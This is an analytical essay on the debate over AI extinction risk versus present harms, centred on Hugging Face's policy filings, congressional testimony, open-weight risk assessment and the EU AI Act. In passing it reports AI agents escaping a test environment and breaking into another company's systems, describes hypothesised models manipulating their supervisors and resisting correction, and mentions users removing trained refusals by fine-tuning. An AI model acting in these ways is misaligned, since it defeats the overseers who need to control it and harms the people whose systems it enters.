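People who read about extinction came to think AI was more capable of causing it, but they did not, on the whole, worry less about immediate harm. Six of the seven results on immediate harm showed more worry, though only one of these was statistically convincing. In every group, people rated immediate harm as more likely than existential harm.

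The exception deserves more attention than the paper's title suggests. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms almost half a point lower, a result that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Such a drop would be expected if harms like bias seem small compared with extinction. The third experiment did not reproduce the drop, and it probably deserves more trust because it was larger and had each person rate every statement instead of one picked at random. Still, the simple average of the two results is a drop of about 0.16 on a ten-point scale, and a small effect remains possible.

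A more serious limit of the design is that the control group read nothing, so the experiment shows only the effect of reading five extra stories about extinction. Critics fear that such stories replace others, for example that an editor who runs one drops an investigation of facial recognition. Participants could also raise their ratings of every concern at once, whereas spending more of a fixed budget on one concern leaves less for the others. And they were members of the public answering straight after reading, while the critics' complaint is largely about legislators, editors and funders over several years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, rightly accepts the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes herself told the University of Zurich only that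 discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

The fullest evidence on institutions comes from a late-2023 analysis by Grunewald, which Swoboda and colleagues rely on. Grunewald works in AI governance and says he is closer to the people worried about extinction. He looked at policy, internet searches, Twitter followers, grants and the history of environmentalism.

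On policy, Grunewald pointed to President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which came at the end of the year in which extinction had been most in the news. The order dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Joy Buolamwini, whose work on face recognition had helped to inspire model cards, called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress also introduced bills on deepfakes, privacy and workers' rights. The British government's AI Safety Summit that November fits the critics' account better. By Grunewald's count, three of its four discussions of risk concerned subjects related to extinction, and one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness together. The organisers argued that existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle present harms. Climate summits leave out litter for similar reasons, but this reasoning applies less well to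 discrimination by software sold worldwide, which is hardly a local problem.

Grunewald found that search interest in extinction from AI had no detectable effect on interest in most other subjects. When it rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity normally varies), interest in Buolamwini's campaign group, the Algorithmic Justice League, rose by about 0.3 standard deviations and interest in copyright fell by about 0.3. Interest in "AI ethics" fell by about 0.1, a small but statistically significant drop. Copyright is a vague search term, and Grunewald admits that his model leaves out other causes that could affect both kinds of search. Well-known critics such as Bender gained Twitter followers at least as fast after the warnings as before.

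The grants are stronger evidence because they involve real money. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after both appeals, it gave $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Its support for Gebru's institute rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. However, foundations take months to decide, so some of this money may reflect opinions formed before the spring. The comparison with environmentalism is inconclusive, because Grunewald could not tell whether concern about climate change had hurt the fight against air pollution.

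All five strands share a weakness. ChatGPT drew more attention to every AI issue in 2023, so funding and attention for present harms could have grown even if the warnings slowed that growth. Grunewald calls each strand weak and makes only a modest claim for them together. Later events mostly support him. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues count this against the distraction argument, though a critic could answer that legislators spent months on a bill that never became law. When Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, he removed its provisions on both bias and dangerous capabilities.

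There is also some doubt that extinction warnings attract much attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want more public engagement in governing AI, report that campaigns built on existential risk have not produced lasting mobilisation, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If extinction warnings have not moved the public, they are unlikely to have drawn much of its concern away from other issues.

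The critics' best answer is to drop the claim about the public. Even if most people worry more about biased hiring software than about extinction, as the Zurich experiments suggest, ministers might take their cues from a few eminent scientists and company heads and assign their scarce specialists to test new models for catastrophic capabilities. Hiring software would then go unregulated even though voters still cared about it. The survey evidence doesn't contradict this, and the British summit is an example of how it might begin. The review of anthropomorphism cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas have made documented harms less visible. Showing that this happens generally would require counting hearings, staff and grants over several years and estimating what they would have been otherwise. Until someone does that, premise 2 is plausible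 for particular institutions but unproven as a general rule.

### Hypothetical powers

Luccioni told Vice that the risk of AI destroying humanity was "very hypothetical", and that it was misleading to put it on the same level as climate change and pandemics, which affect millions of people now. The statement compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war, not climate change. The comparison with nuclear war weakens her objection, because no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and hardly anyone thinks governments should wait for another nuclear attack before making the risk a priority.

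A danger can be hypothetical because it hasn't happened yet, or because there is no good reason to expect it. Only the second would justify ignoring it. Luccioni's observation that nobody knows what will happen in 20 years supports the first reading and counts against the second, since someone who really doesn't know can't put the chance near zero. Even a small chance of the worst outcomes may be enough reason to take them seriously, as implied by the title of *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday.

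Tech Policy Press published a subtler objection, that such warnings are "ultimately unfalsifiable" because nobody can disprove something that has not quite happened. This is true of the claim that AI will someday kill everyone, but people can check for the steps towards it, such as whether systems get better at long tasks, resist correction in tests or leave the environments meant to hold them. A forecaster who predicted these things and saw none of them for ten years should become less worried.

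Some warnings also concern AI far less capable than superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues distinguish the fear that a system will pursue its own goals from the fear that people will use AI to make weapons of mass destruction. For the second, they cite a 2022 demonstration in which researchers took an AI program designed to find medicines and had it propose thousands of possible chemical weapons, some potentially deadlier than any known. A list of molecules is still far from a weapon, and further from extinction, but the program already existed and could produce the list.

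In 2023 the premise described the main worry reasonably well. Machines with superhuman general abilities did not exist, and experts disagreed about whether they would. Hoes and Gilardi quote a survey of machine learning researchers in which the median estimate of the chance of an outcome such as extinction was 5%. That is too high to dismiss, but it does not show a consensus that such an outcome is likely. AI systems have since become far more capable, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. A person can still think extinction very unlikely, but calling the abilities in question imaginary is no longer a sufficient argument.

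### Who gains from the warnings

The evidence for a commercial motive is circumstantial but worth taking seriously. A week before he signed the extinction statement, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that the company might "cease operations" in the European Union because of the AI Act, whose draft would have made developers publish summaries of the copyrighted material they trained on. Bender was not surprised that companies in that position would try to "reframe the discussion". Signing the statement also committed people to nothing, while the pause letter would have set OpenAI back six months. Vice reported that nobody from the company had signed the letter.

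This pattern fits an executive who uses talk of the distant future to avoid obligations now. It also fits one who believes the danger is real and thinks his own laboratory should reach the technology first because others would be more careless. Altman's conduct isn't enough to tell which he is. If he hoped to divert European legislators, he failed, because the final Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content.

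Swoboda and colleagues reply that companies usually play down the dangers of what they sell, as tobacco and energy companies did, and that frightening politicians is a risky way to avoid regulation. The comparison with tobacco and energy is weaker than it looks, because AI companies' customers and investors are paying for power, and a product that might end the world sounds powerful, whereas nobody buys cigarettes because they are deadly. Their better reply is that the success of ChatGPT explains the growth in generative AI funding, which rose almost eightfold in 2023 to $25.2 billion, more simply than talk of extinction does.

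The motive also doesn't explain why many people gave the warning. Hinton had left Google before he signed, and Bengio was a university professor. Some executives made the distraction argument themselves. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, contrasted doomsday scenarios with immediate and tangible risks. Meta was publishing the weights of its models at the time and stood to lose if governments restricted powerful ones, and Hugging Face makes its money from models that other people share. Ruling out everyone with an interest in the outcome would leave few people in the debate.

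Even a proven motive would not make a warning false. Locksmiths profit from the fear of burglary, but burglaries still happen. Motive matters when someone's word is the only evidence, so anyone who believes in the danger just because Altman signed a statement should believe it less after considering what he might gain. Someone persuaded by the argument for the danger has no such reason to doubt it, because the quality of an argument doesn't depend on who makes it.

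Premise 4 is most useful as advice about regulation. A company could exploit a real danger, for instance by asking for licences that only large laboratories can afford, or for rules that apply only to systems nobody has built. Luccioni's suspicion is a good reason to check what such proposals would require of the company next year, but not a reason to doubt that the danger is real.

### Remedies for both kinds of harm

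The critics are right that people know how to reduce many present harms, or at least how to look for them. *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (Solaiman, Talat and colleagues, 2023) sets out ways to assess effects such as bias, loss of privacy and environmental impact. Its authors include Mitchell, Luccioni and Jernite, as well as Lama Ahmad of OpenAI, so the dispute over extinction did not prevent cooperation on present harms. However, the Hub's record on deepfakes shows that known remedies are not always applied.

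Some of these remedies are more likely than others to reduce later dangers too. The most likely is access for independent testers. A law that lets outside experts examine a model before release allows them to test whether it discriminates and whether it could help someone make biological weapons, although the two tests need different specialists. The pause letter asked for outside audits, and Luccioni asked for disclosure of what models can do, so the two sides were already close on this point. Energy reporting could also help, though less obviously. A regulator who knows how much electricity a training run used can estimate its size, and so has some idea which new models to examine first.

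Legal liability only partly addresses extinction risk. The prospect of paying damages makes a company more careful about ordinary failures, but no company could pay for a catastrophe, and nobody would be left to sue after an extinction. Labels on synthetic media help against deception but do little about a system that escapes control. Paying artists for their work and data workers a decent wage is good for its own sake, but it also does little about loss of control, because a model trained entirely on licensed books could still end up with the wrong goals.

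Swoboda and colleagues examine a related claim they call the argument from human frailty. On this view, AI becomes dangerous through ordinary human failings such as haste, greed and believing the hype. Societies have good reason to restrain those failings anyway, so they need not spend much on scenarios of AI takeover. Swoboda and colleagues reply, convincingly, that somebody has to study the scenarios to find out which failings matter most. Counting every possible error as a human failing would save the argument but make it useless as a guide to action.

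*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harms of existing AI can make other threats to humanity worse. Disinformation, for example, could stop governments from cooperating in a pandemic or a nuclear crisis. If so, someone who cares only about extinction should still want much of what Mitchell and Luccioni want. The paper describes itself as a first step and doesn't estimate the size of the effect, so it can't show that present harms deserve most of the effort. Alignment researchers have also helped with present harms. They did much to develop the method of training models on people's judgements of their answers, which makes ordinary chatbots less abusive.

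Some people took this position from the start. In 2023 Alondra Nelson, a former science adviser to President Biden, signed a statement against AI harms with Gebru and researchers from Google DeepMind. According to VentureBeat, she also cited an AI policy working group's view that present harms and "uncertain hazards and risks on the horizon" both need urgent attention.

The two concerns conflict most over openness. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, accepted that the pause letter raised valid long-term concerns, but warned that its exaggerations would lead companies to lock down their models further and make real security problems harder to fix. Many people who fear extinction want the most capable models kept closed, because nobody can recall weights once they are released. Auditing doesn't always require publication, since outside testers can examine a closed model if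 the law gives them access. But researchers need the weights to take a model apart, retrain it or study it without its maker's permission, and for the most capable models, that is the release the other side most wants to prevent.

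## 2023 to 2026: testimony and comments to United States policymakers

Hugging Face answered 18 requests from federal agencies for written comment on policy between June 2022 and March 2026. Its staff have also spoken to Congress, sometimes for the company and sometimes for themselves. They mostly asked for research funding, documentation and freedom to publish model weights. They rarely mentioned extinction, and Mitchell addressed it most directly, speaking for herself.

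### Congress in 2023

Delangue testified before the House science committee on 22 June 2023, about three weeks after the extinction statement. His *Written Testimony of Clement Delangue* (Delangue, 2023) did not mention extinction and treated the danger as misuse and concealment. He wrote that a fully open system can attract malicious people and that a fully closed one can hide illegal or harmful data from auditors. He asked for more money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, and for the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a plan to give academics and small companies computing power and data.

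One of his examples shows how open weights can help safety research. Researchers at the University of Maryland developed a way to watermark machine-written text by having the model choose words in a hidden pattern that software can detect. They needed to control how the model picks each word, so they used OPT, which Meta had released for download.

Delangue also argued that developers who document a serious risk become less likely to continue in that direction. This is doubtful, because the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had just signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and their companies continued to develop it. In his opening statement, he told the committee that open science and open-source AI were "extremely aligned with the American values and interests", as VentureBeat reported.

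Mitchell told House Democrats on 26 July that the remedies for unsafe AI are "rather dry and boring": setting goals before development starts, choosing and measuring the training data, testing for foreseeable uses and groups, and documenting everything. She did not mention extinction. Her most serious examples concerned persuasion tailored to each person and delivered to billions, such as systems that push people towards violence or swindle older people.

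She called foresight a skill and said some companies were wrong to call it impossible. She thought that people who have suffered discrimination are often the best at it. That is plausible for harms that resemble earlier ones. Their experience is less help with a superintelligence, which nobody has experienced, though people who warn about extinction would say they are practising foresight too.

### Mitchell beside the former OpenAI staff

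On 17 September 2024, Mitchell testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in her personal capacity, and Hugging Face does not list the testimony among its own. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024) records the hearing. The other witnesses were William Saunders, who had spent three years on OpenAI's alignment team; Helen Toner, who had served on OpenAI's board; and David Evan Harris, who had worked on responsible AI at Meta. Saunders estimated at least a 10% chance of something catastrophically dangerous within about three years. Toner said that many people inside the leading AI companies took the possibility of extinction seriously.

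In *Written Testimony for the U.S. Senate Subcommittee*, Mitchell (2024) acknowledged the divide over whether present harms or existential risk should come first, but wrote that "the solutions are largely the same". She argued that just as a model trained on pictures of children can probably generate them, a model is most likely to activate weapons and lie about it when its training data contains something similar. She compared developers to people who bake cakes without knowing what the eggs do. She therefore wanted researchers to vary the training data under controlled conditions, starting with small models and increasing the size step by step, and to record which data lead to which behaviour.

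This proposal is strong for dangerous knowledge, because a model that has never read about making pathogens is less useful to someone who wants to make one, and later users can't remove that protection as easily as a trained refusal. It is much weaker against loss of control. Saunders told the senators that supervisors reward today's systems for appearing to do the right thing, and that future systems may find new ways to manipulate those supervisors. A system could learn to manipulate them from the reward, without an example to copy. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero became better at chess than any human without studying human games. Mitchell conceded in a note that researchers disagree about whether a model can produce something with no counterpart in its data, and much of her case depends on the answer.

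The witnesses agreed far more about legislation. Toner wanted transparency rules, research on measurement, outside audits, protection for whistleblowers, more technical staff in government and clearer liability. Mitchell asked for most of the same things, including audits under confidentiality agreements where a company could not publish its data. Harris, a sociologist who worked on bias and deepfakes, said he had sat in conferences full of computer scientists who had devoted their careers to preventing extinction, and found that they wanted nearly the same laws he did.

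This is good evidence for one premise of the distraction argument, that remedies for present harms would also reduce later dangers. But it also counts against the argument's conclusion, because if the same laws serve both purposes, critics lose little when a senator votes for them out of fear of extinction.

However, the agreement may not extend beyond first steps. Saunders wanted requirements that tighten once tests find a dangerous capability. Mitchell preferred rules about what developers must show, such as equal performance across groups, rather than rules about how they must work. She wrote that due diligence can determine whether anyone should develop a technology at all, but she did not propose giving anyone the authority to block development.

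### The marginal-risk method

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to study powerful models with public weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) took on the study and asked for comments in February 2024. In a 20-page response, Hugging Face (2024) asked NTIA to judge openness by a model's data and its methods of training and deployment, as well as its weights. It recommended starting with voluntary reporting and applying extra scrutiny to any model, open or closed, with heavy use or large computing needs.

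Hugging Face also objected to relying on a single cutoff, such as the order's 10^26 operations in training, because computing power is a poor guide to what a model can do. The models that worried the company most, which clone voices or make sexual images, fall far below that cutoff. But the order's cutoff was meant to pick out the few models that might have new and dangerous abilities, and the criticism is fair only of a cutoff meant to catch every harm.

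Hugging Face wrote little about catastrophe in the comment. It suggested that existing controls on information should apply in high-risk settings, and that developers can check whether their data covers subjects such as nuclear devices. It did not mention loss of control. The company also told NTIA that it requires documentation for anything on the Hub with more than 10,000 downloads, which appears to conflict with its course for developers, where model cards are optional. Perhaps documentation becomes mandatory only when a model becomes popular.

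The comment cites *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and 23 others, among them Jernite. Kapoor and colleagues set out a method for estimating marginal risk, the added danger that Kilcher had challenged his critics to name in the case of GPT-4chan. The method has six steps:

1. Identify the threat: who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
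2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. List the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Hugging Face told NTIA that fake sexual images of real people were the most serious and pressing risk of new models. Making one takes an ordinary photograph and no special skill, and the person who does it may be a pupil at the victim's school. People could already make such pictures with photo-editing software, but it took practice and time. The existing defences, mainly laws and the removal of images from websites, mostly apply after the picture has spread.

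Open image generators add a great deal to that, because they cut the work to minutes and users can train them further on one person's face. Harris cited Graphika, a firm that studies online networks, which named better open-source generators as a big reason for the rise of undressing apps. New defences can't do much about models already in circulation, but developers can keep sexual images out of the training data for future ones. The main uncertainty is how many of the pictures people would have made with closed services if open generators weren't available.

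Hugging Face's comment to NTIA argues that open weights can be riskier than a hosted service when three conditions hold: someone misusing the model needs to retrain it in ways the service does not allow, software can easily recognise the harmful content, and the service's safeguards withstand simple tricks. If any condition fails, the host's safeguards would have achieved little anyway. In 2024, making fake nudes by training an image generator on a victim's face met the first condition. Software can recognise nudity fairly well, though not whether the person agreed to it. The third condition held only in part, and the company cited fake nudes of Taylor Swift when discussing how people get round ordinary moderation. On balance, open weights made this harm worse, so the test does not simply favour openness.

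Assessments of marginal risk go out of date. Kapoor and colleagues found that existing research was too limited to determine the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. In 2024 one could reasonably say that an open model added little to what a competent hacker already had. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, any open model of similar ability would need a new assessment.

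The method also cannot determine what to do when evidence is missing. Stanford HAI's *Response to NTIA's Request for Comment on Dual Use Open Foundation Models* (2024) urged policymakers to consider marginal risk, and supporters of open weights usually conclude that governments should not restrict what nobody has shown to be dangerous. That conclusion is sensible for harms that people can stop once they notice them, but it is much harder to defend when the first proof of danger might be a catastrophe.

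### The irreversibility objection

Harris told the senators that once a company releases open weights, "you never get them back". His example was Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator whose training data, he said, included thousands of images of child sexual abuse. After he asked the companies involved about it, Runway, which had helped make the model, removed its copy from Hugging Face. Other people's copies stayed there, and users uploaded dozens more. Mitchell answered that she had not known this and offered to follow up. She added that researchers who search for such images risk breaking the law.

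Elizabeth Seger and colleagues had made the general case a year earlier in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). After a release, the developer can't withdraw the weights, repair every copy or see who is using them. With a little further training, users can often make a model answer requests it had learned to refuse. Both problems grow with capability, because a stronger model can give a malicious person more help that search engines and older tools can't. Seger and colleagues accept that open release has so far brought large benefits for most software and most AI models. But they argue that the risks may outweigh the benefits for some highly capable models, and that developers could obtain many of those benefits in other ways, such as giving vetted researchers access.

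The first of several replies in Hugging Face's comment is that secrecy only gains time. Hugging Face argues that every recent prominent closed model has had a comparable open successor, as BLOOM and OPT followed GPT-3. But that time is valuable if people use it to repair the weaknesses that a new model can exploit. Every developer could also make the same argument in turn. Suppose that each of ten releases makes some attack 10% easier than the one before. Each release adds little marginal risk, but after the tenth the attack is about 2.6 times as easy. A fair assessment would compare a release with the world before the whole series as well as with the previous model.

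Closed models can also be stolen. Saunders said that for long periods he and hundreds of colleagues could have bypassed OpenAI's controls and stolen its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. Nobody can recall stolen weights either, and the public gains no research from the theft. This is a good argument for better security at the laboratories, but it does not show that publication is harmless, since a thief may keep the weights private.

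Saunders agreed that hosted safeguards are imperfect too, since people can still talk every current system into helping with forbidden requests. But a host can cut off access, and governments have begun to rely on that power. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend worldwide access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, within 90 minutes, according to Protect Democracy (2026), a group seeking government records. The department cited its authority over exports, which it had not used in this way before. Whether or not the order was justified, no company could have obeyed it for a model whose weights were already on thousands of private computers.

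Hugging Face prefers to control access on its platform. Mitchell told the senators about gating, which requires a user to provide personal information or a training certificate before downloading a model. The company also told NTIA that removing a model from a platform drastically reduces its availability. But gating no longer controls access once somebody passes the file on. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and the weights were circulating publicly within about two weeks.

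How much this matters depends on the harm. The number of fake nudes depends on how many people can easily make them, so pushing a model onto obscure websites prevents many of them. A biological attack needs only one capable group, and that group would search for the model. Hugging Face's remark that hostile states would build their own models may be right, but it is no reassurance about smaller groups that couldn't.

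Hugging Face's most persuasive reply is that open models help defenders. Researchers used Meta's open Llama 2 to develop a technique for stealing part of a closed model, which let the closed model's makers fix the weakness before criminals used it widely. Other researchers found that some attacks devised on open models also work on closed ones. Hugging Face adds that outsiders who rely on a company's service can't be sure which version of a model they are testing. For most models, these benefits probably exceed the risks. They count for less with a model that could give a small group the means to kill thousands, because defenders may need months or years to act on what they learn, and an attacker may need less time.

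### The AI Action Plan and the filings of 2026

After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the White House asked for comments on an AI Action Plan. Ghosh, Jernite and Solaiman submitted the company's response in March. Hugging Face (2025) asked the government to expand NAIRR, reserve some public computing power for open-source projects and give tax incentives to organisations that contribute public data. It also asked for federal standards for measuring AI's energy efficiency, modelled on the Energy Star label, and for the government to build more capacity to test the systems it buys.

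The case for all this rests on American leadership. Bias, which came up repeatedly in the comment to NTIA a year earlier, is not mentioned by name. The three presumably chose arguments that the new administration would accept, as people who write to governments generally do, so the result is a poor guide to what the company's ethicists care about most.

The submission also doesn't mention catastrophic risk. It calls AI systems "first and foremost digital information systems" and recommends extending established cybersecurity practice to them. That practice covers stolen data and tampered files, but not a system that works towards the wrong goal, because ordinary software has no comparable fault.

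The submission suggests that $4 billion invested in open systems could generate $8 trillion for the companies that use them. The research behind this figure compared the cost of writing existing open-source software once with what companies would spend if each had to replace it separately. The comparison shows how much companies save by sharing software, but not how much a new $4 billion investment would earn.

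The submission also claims that open models have caught up with closed ones and sometimes overtaken them. If so, their benefits are larger, but a new open model may also be the first model of its ability that anyone can download and alter. That makes it hard for advocates to also claim that releasing open models adds almost nothing to what malicious people can do.

By March 2026 Hugging Face had listed three more filings for the year. Two concerned science policy and the scientific workforce. The third, sent in February, responded to NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, had published the request on 8 January to ask, among other things, which security risks are unique to agents. Five months after the company replied, agents broke into its systems.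 The list includes no testimony to Congress on the company's behalf since 2023.

### Agreement and influence

On the main question, federal policy has matched Hugging Face's position. NTIA's *FACT SHEET* (30 July 2024) announced recommendations supporting wide availability of the key components of powerful models. NTIA assessed the marginal risks and wanted the government to monitor them without mandating restrictions, though restrictions remained possible if the evidence changed. The July 2025 AI Action Plan went further in tone, with a section on encouraging open-source and open-weight AI, according to Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source*.

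The administration did not take up the rest of the ethics team's programme. The Action Plan told NIST to delete references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI risk framework, which Hugging Face's submission had praised. It also called for testing the most capable models for national security risks, such as help with weapons. In January 2026 MeriTalk described a push to move NIST from evaluating existential risk to security practices and measurement. On the distraction argument, present harms should have gained attention as existential risk lost it, but in this case bias and climate lost attention too, while security and competition with other countries gained it.

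It is hard to credit Hugging Face with the policies it liked, because many others had asked for much the same thing. NTIA received 332 comments, according to its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report*. In its submission, the think tank Center for Data Innovation (2024) argued that restricting open models would slow innovation without reducing risk. In comments on the Action Plan, the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI, also asked for support for open source and NAIRR. The White House wanted to win what it called the AI race, which would have given it reason to favour widely used American models even without Hugging Face's advice.

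Better evidence of influence would be an official who credited Hugging Face, a draft that changed after its comment, or the adoption of a request that few others had made. Its more distinctive requests, such as energy ratings and documentation of training data, have been less successful. If Hugging Face did influence policy, it was most likely through the marginal-risk method, which Jernite helped write and NTIA used, though Stanford scholars were urging the same idea on the agency in the same month.

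## 2023 to 2026: the European AI Act and its rules for open models

Hugging Face's comments on how to apply the AI Act, a binding European law, contain the closest thing it has to an official view on losing control of AI. The European Commission, the EU's executive, first proposed the Act as a law on high-risk uses of AI. Under that proposal, someone who published a model had no duties unless the model became part of a high-risk system. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add duties for the makers of foundation models, large models that other developers adapt to many tasks.

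### The joint paper

Those additions prompted six organisations to publish a joint paper on 26 July 2023, according to Open Future's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* (2023). The signatories were Hugging Face, the think tank Open Future, the code-sharing site GitHub, the licensing body Creative Commons, and EleutherAI and LAION, which build open models and datasets. They wanted to amend the Act rather than defeat it, and Hugging Face's announcement, *AI Policy @🤗: Open ML Considerations in the EU AI Act*, calls it "a ground-breaking piece of legislation".

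The paper, which EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* reproduces in full, objects to four of the duties Parliament proposed as impractical for volunteers. A quality management system presupposes a finished product and staff who know the law. Independent auditors cost money. Someone would have to keep documents for ten years, although EleutherAI had existed for nearly three years without being a legal entity. Only the owner of a computing cluster can accurately log the energy a model uses. The last objection is the weakest, because BigScience had trained BLOOM on a borrowed supercomputer and still produced a useful estimate of the electricity used in training.

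The six organisations made five requests, and the final Act met some of them.

| Request in July 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|
| Define "AI component" | A recital lists what open-source components include, but there is no binding definition |
| Keep collaborative development and public repositories outside the Act | Largely granted for smaller components, but makers of general-purpose models still have duties |
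| Create an AI Office that involves open-source developers | The Office exists, with an advisory forum, and enforces the rules on models |
| Let researchers do limited testing in real-world conditions | Research is exempt, but real-world testing is not |
| Put lighter duties on less powerful or non-commercial foundation models | Granted, mainly through a computing threshold |

Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, which guide courts but create no duties. *Recital 103*, as published by the European Commission, states that offering a component through an open repository does not in itself count as making money from it. *Recital 89*, as reproduced by the German data-protection firm DATUREX, exempts makers of open components from duties towards companies that build on them. The exemption does not cover general-purpose models, the final Act's name for roughly what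 Parliament had called foundation models. The Act treats offering such a model for download as one way of putting it on the market.

The fourth request was the least successful. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that scientists who publish models alongside their papers on sites such as Hugging Face may be liable under the Act, despite its stated commitment not to interfere with research.

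### What open developers need not do

Makers of general-purpose models have four duties under the European Commission's *Article 53*. They must write technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Makers of open models are exempt from the first two if the licence lets people use, change and redistribute the model, and if they publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use.

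In one respect this is more lenient than the joint paper, which had listed technical documentation, data governance and risk assessment among the duties for every foundation model on the market. The result is odd for a company that had promoted model cards for years. Recital 89 encourages developers to write model cards, but only for components other than general-purpose models.

The other two duties remain because publishing a model's weights reveals little about its training data, as the European Commission's *Recital 104* explains. The French consultancy inno3, in *Open Source and AI*, calls the exclusion of open systems "largely formal" for this reason, and notes that the Act's definition of openness does not guarantee access to training data. In the terms Hugging Face's researchers use, the exemption encourages open weights rather than open science. The compulsory summary of training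 data is therefore probably more useful than the exemption, since most downloads from the Hub now go to models whose makers do not disclose their training data.

A developer who charges for an open model, or sells technical support for it, can lose the exemption. A developer who tries to prevent misuse may also lose it. DATUREX reproduces a recital that allows an open licence to require users to credit the original maker and keep comparable terms, but BLOOM's ethical licence also forbids 13 uses. Those restrictions make BLOOM's claim to the exemption doubtful, although the joint paper cited BLOOM as an example of the kind of project the law should protect.

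### The computing threshold

The exemption disappears entirely for a model with systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes such risk when training took more than 10^25 operations, the basic additions and multiplications a computer performs. Training a language model takes about six operations for each parameter and each token: two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. For BLOOM this gives:

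6 × 176 billion parameters × 366 billion tokens ≈ 3.9 × 10^23 operations

BLOOM's training compute was about 26 times below the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. This estimate includes the 25 billion tokens repeated at the end of training; without them, the total would be 3.6 × 10^23. The 384 processors that trained BLOOM in 118 days would have needed more than eight years to reach the threshold.

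Hugging Face had complained to the American government that computing power is a poor guide to what a model can do. The Act partly addresses this complaint by letting the Commission designate a model that used less computing power if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, including after a warning from a panel of scientists. The Commission must also update the threshold when technology makes that necessary. Many of the Hub's users adapt someone else's model, which does not automatically give them all of a provider's duties, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

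Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* warns that makers of open models above the systemic-risk threshold must meet all the obligations for such models. The classification depends on how powerful or influential a model is, not on the marginal risk of publishing it. This approach suits dangers that a developer could create before releasing a model, but it doesn't count what outsiders learn from open weights in a company's favor.

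### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

The Act left much of the detail to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted between late 2024 and July 2025. Companies can follow the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. Hugging Face commented on several drafts and lists the comments among its official filings. These comments are company policy, unlike the remarks Mitchell and Luccioni made to reporters in 2023.

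The first draft named six systemic risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; large-scale manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024) calls loss of control "a speculative notion without a clear definition or threat model". It argues that large-scale harm is most likely to come from companies using immature AI everywhere at once, a risk the list missed. For example, AI-written code might cause a worldwide computer failure like the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, or a system that summarises people's histories might wrongly deny many of them unemployment benefit.

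These are good examples, and they fit the Act's definition of systemic risk. The company also made a version of the distraction argument, calling the list at worst a "(partial) red herring" that would divert effort from better-supported risks. The argument is more plausible here than in public debate, because a developer has a limited number of people working on compliance.

By the third draft, in March 2025, automated AI research and discrimination were no longer on the compulsory list of risks. Hugging Face accepted the inclusion of cyberattacks, which it called "by far the most concrete" of the four remaining risks, and opposed the other three. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025) describes loss of control as "closer to a science-fiction scenario" than to a plausible hazard. It dismisses much of the evidence for that risk as the work of companies that profit from seeming to have powerful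 models and do not let outsiders check their training data. Hugging Face asked the drafters to at least move the three risks to an optional list until the next review, two years later.

Hugging Face's main practical argument was that a small developer cannot prove it has been careful when scientists have not agreed on a test. A large company can always produce a report that looks relevant. The drafters expected the rules to affect only 5 to 15 companies, but Hugging Face replied that small teams increasingly build models as good as the best. If so, those models could also be as dangerous. The lack of an agreed test justifies flexibility in how developers assess risks, and sharing the cost of better tests, but not skipping the assessment.

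The break-in by OpenAI's agents sixteen months later showed that the company had been right to take cyberattacks seriously. It had been wrong to call loss of control implausible, since a developer had temporarily lost control of its own agents. The break-in doesn't settle whether people could lose control permanently, but the filing had dismissed loss of control of any kind.

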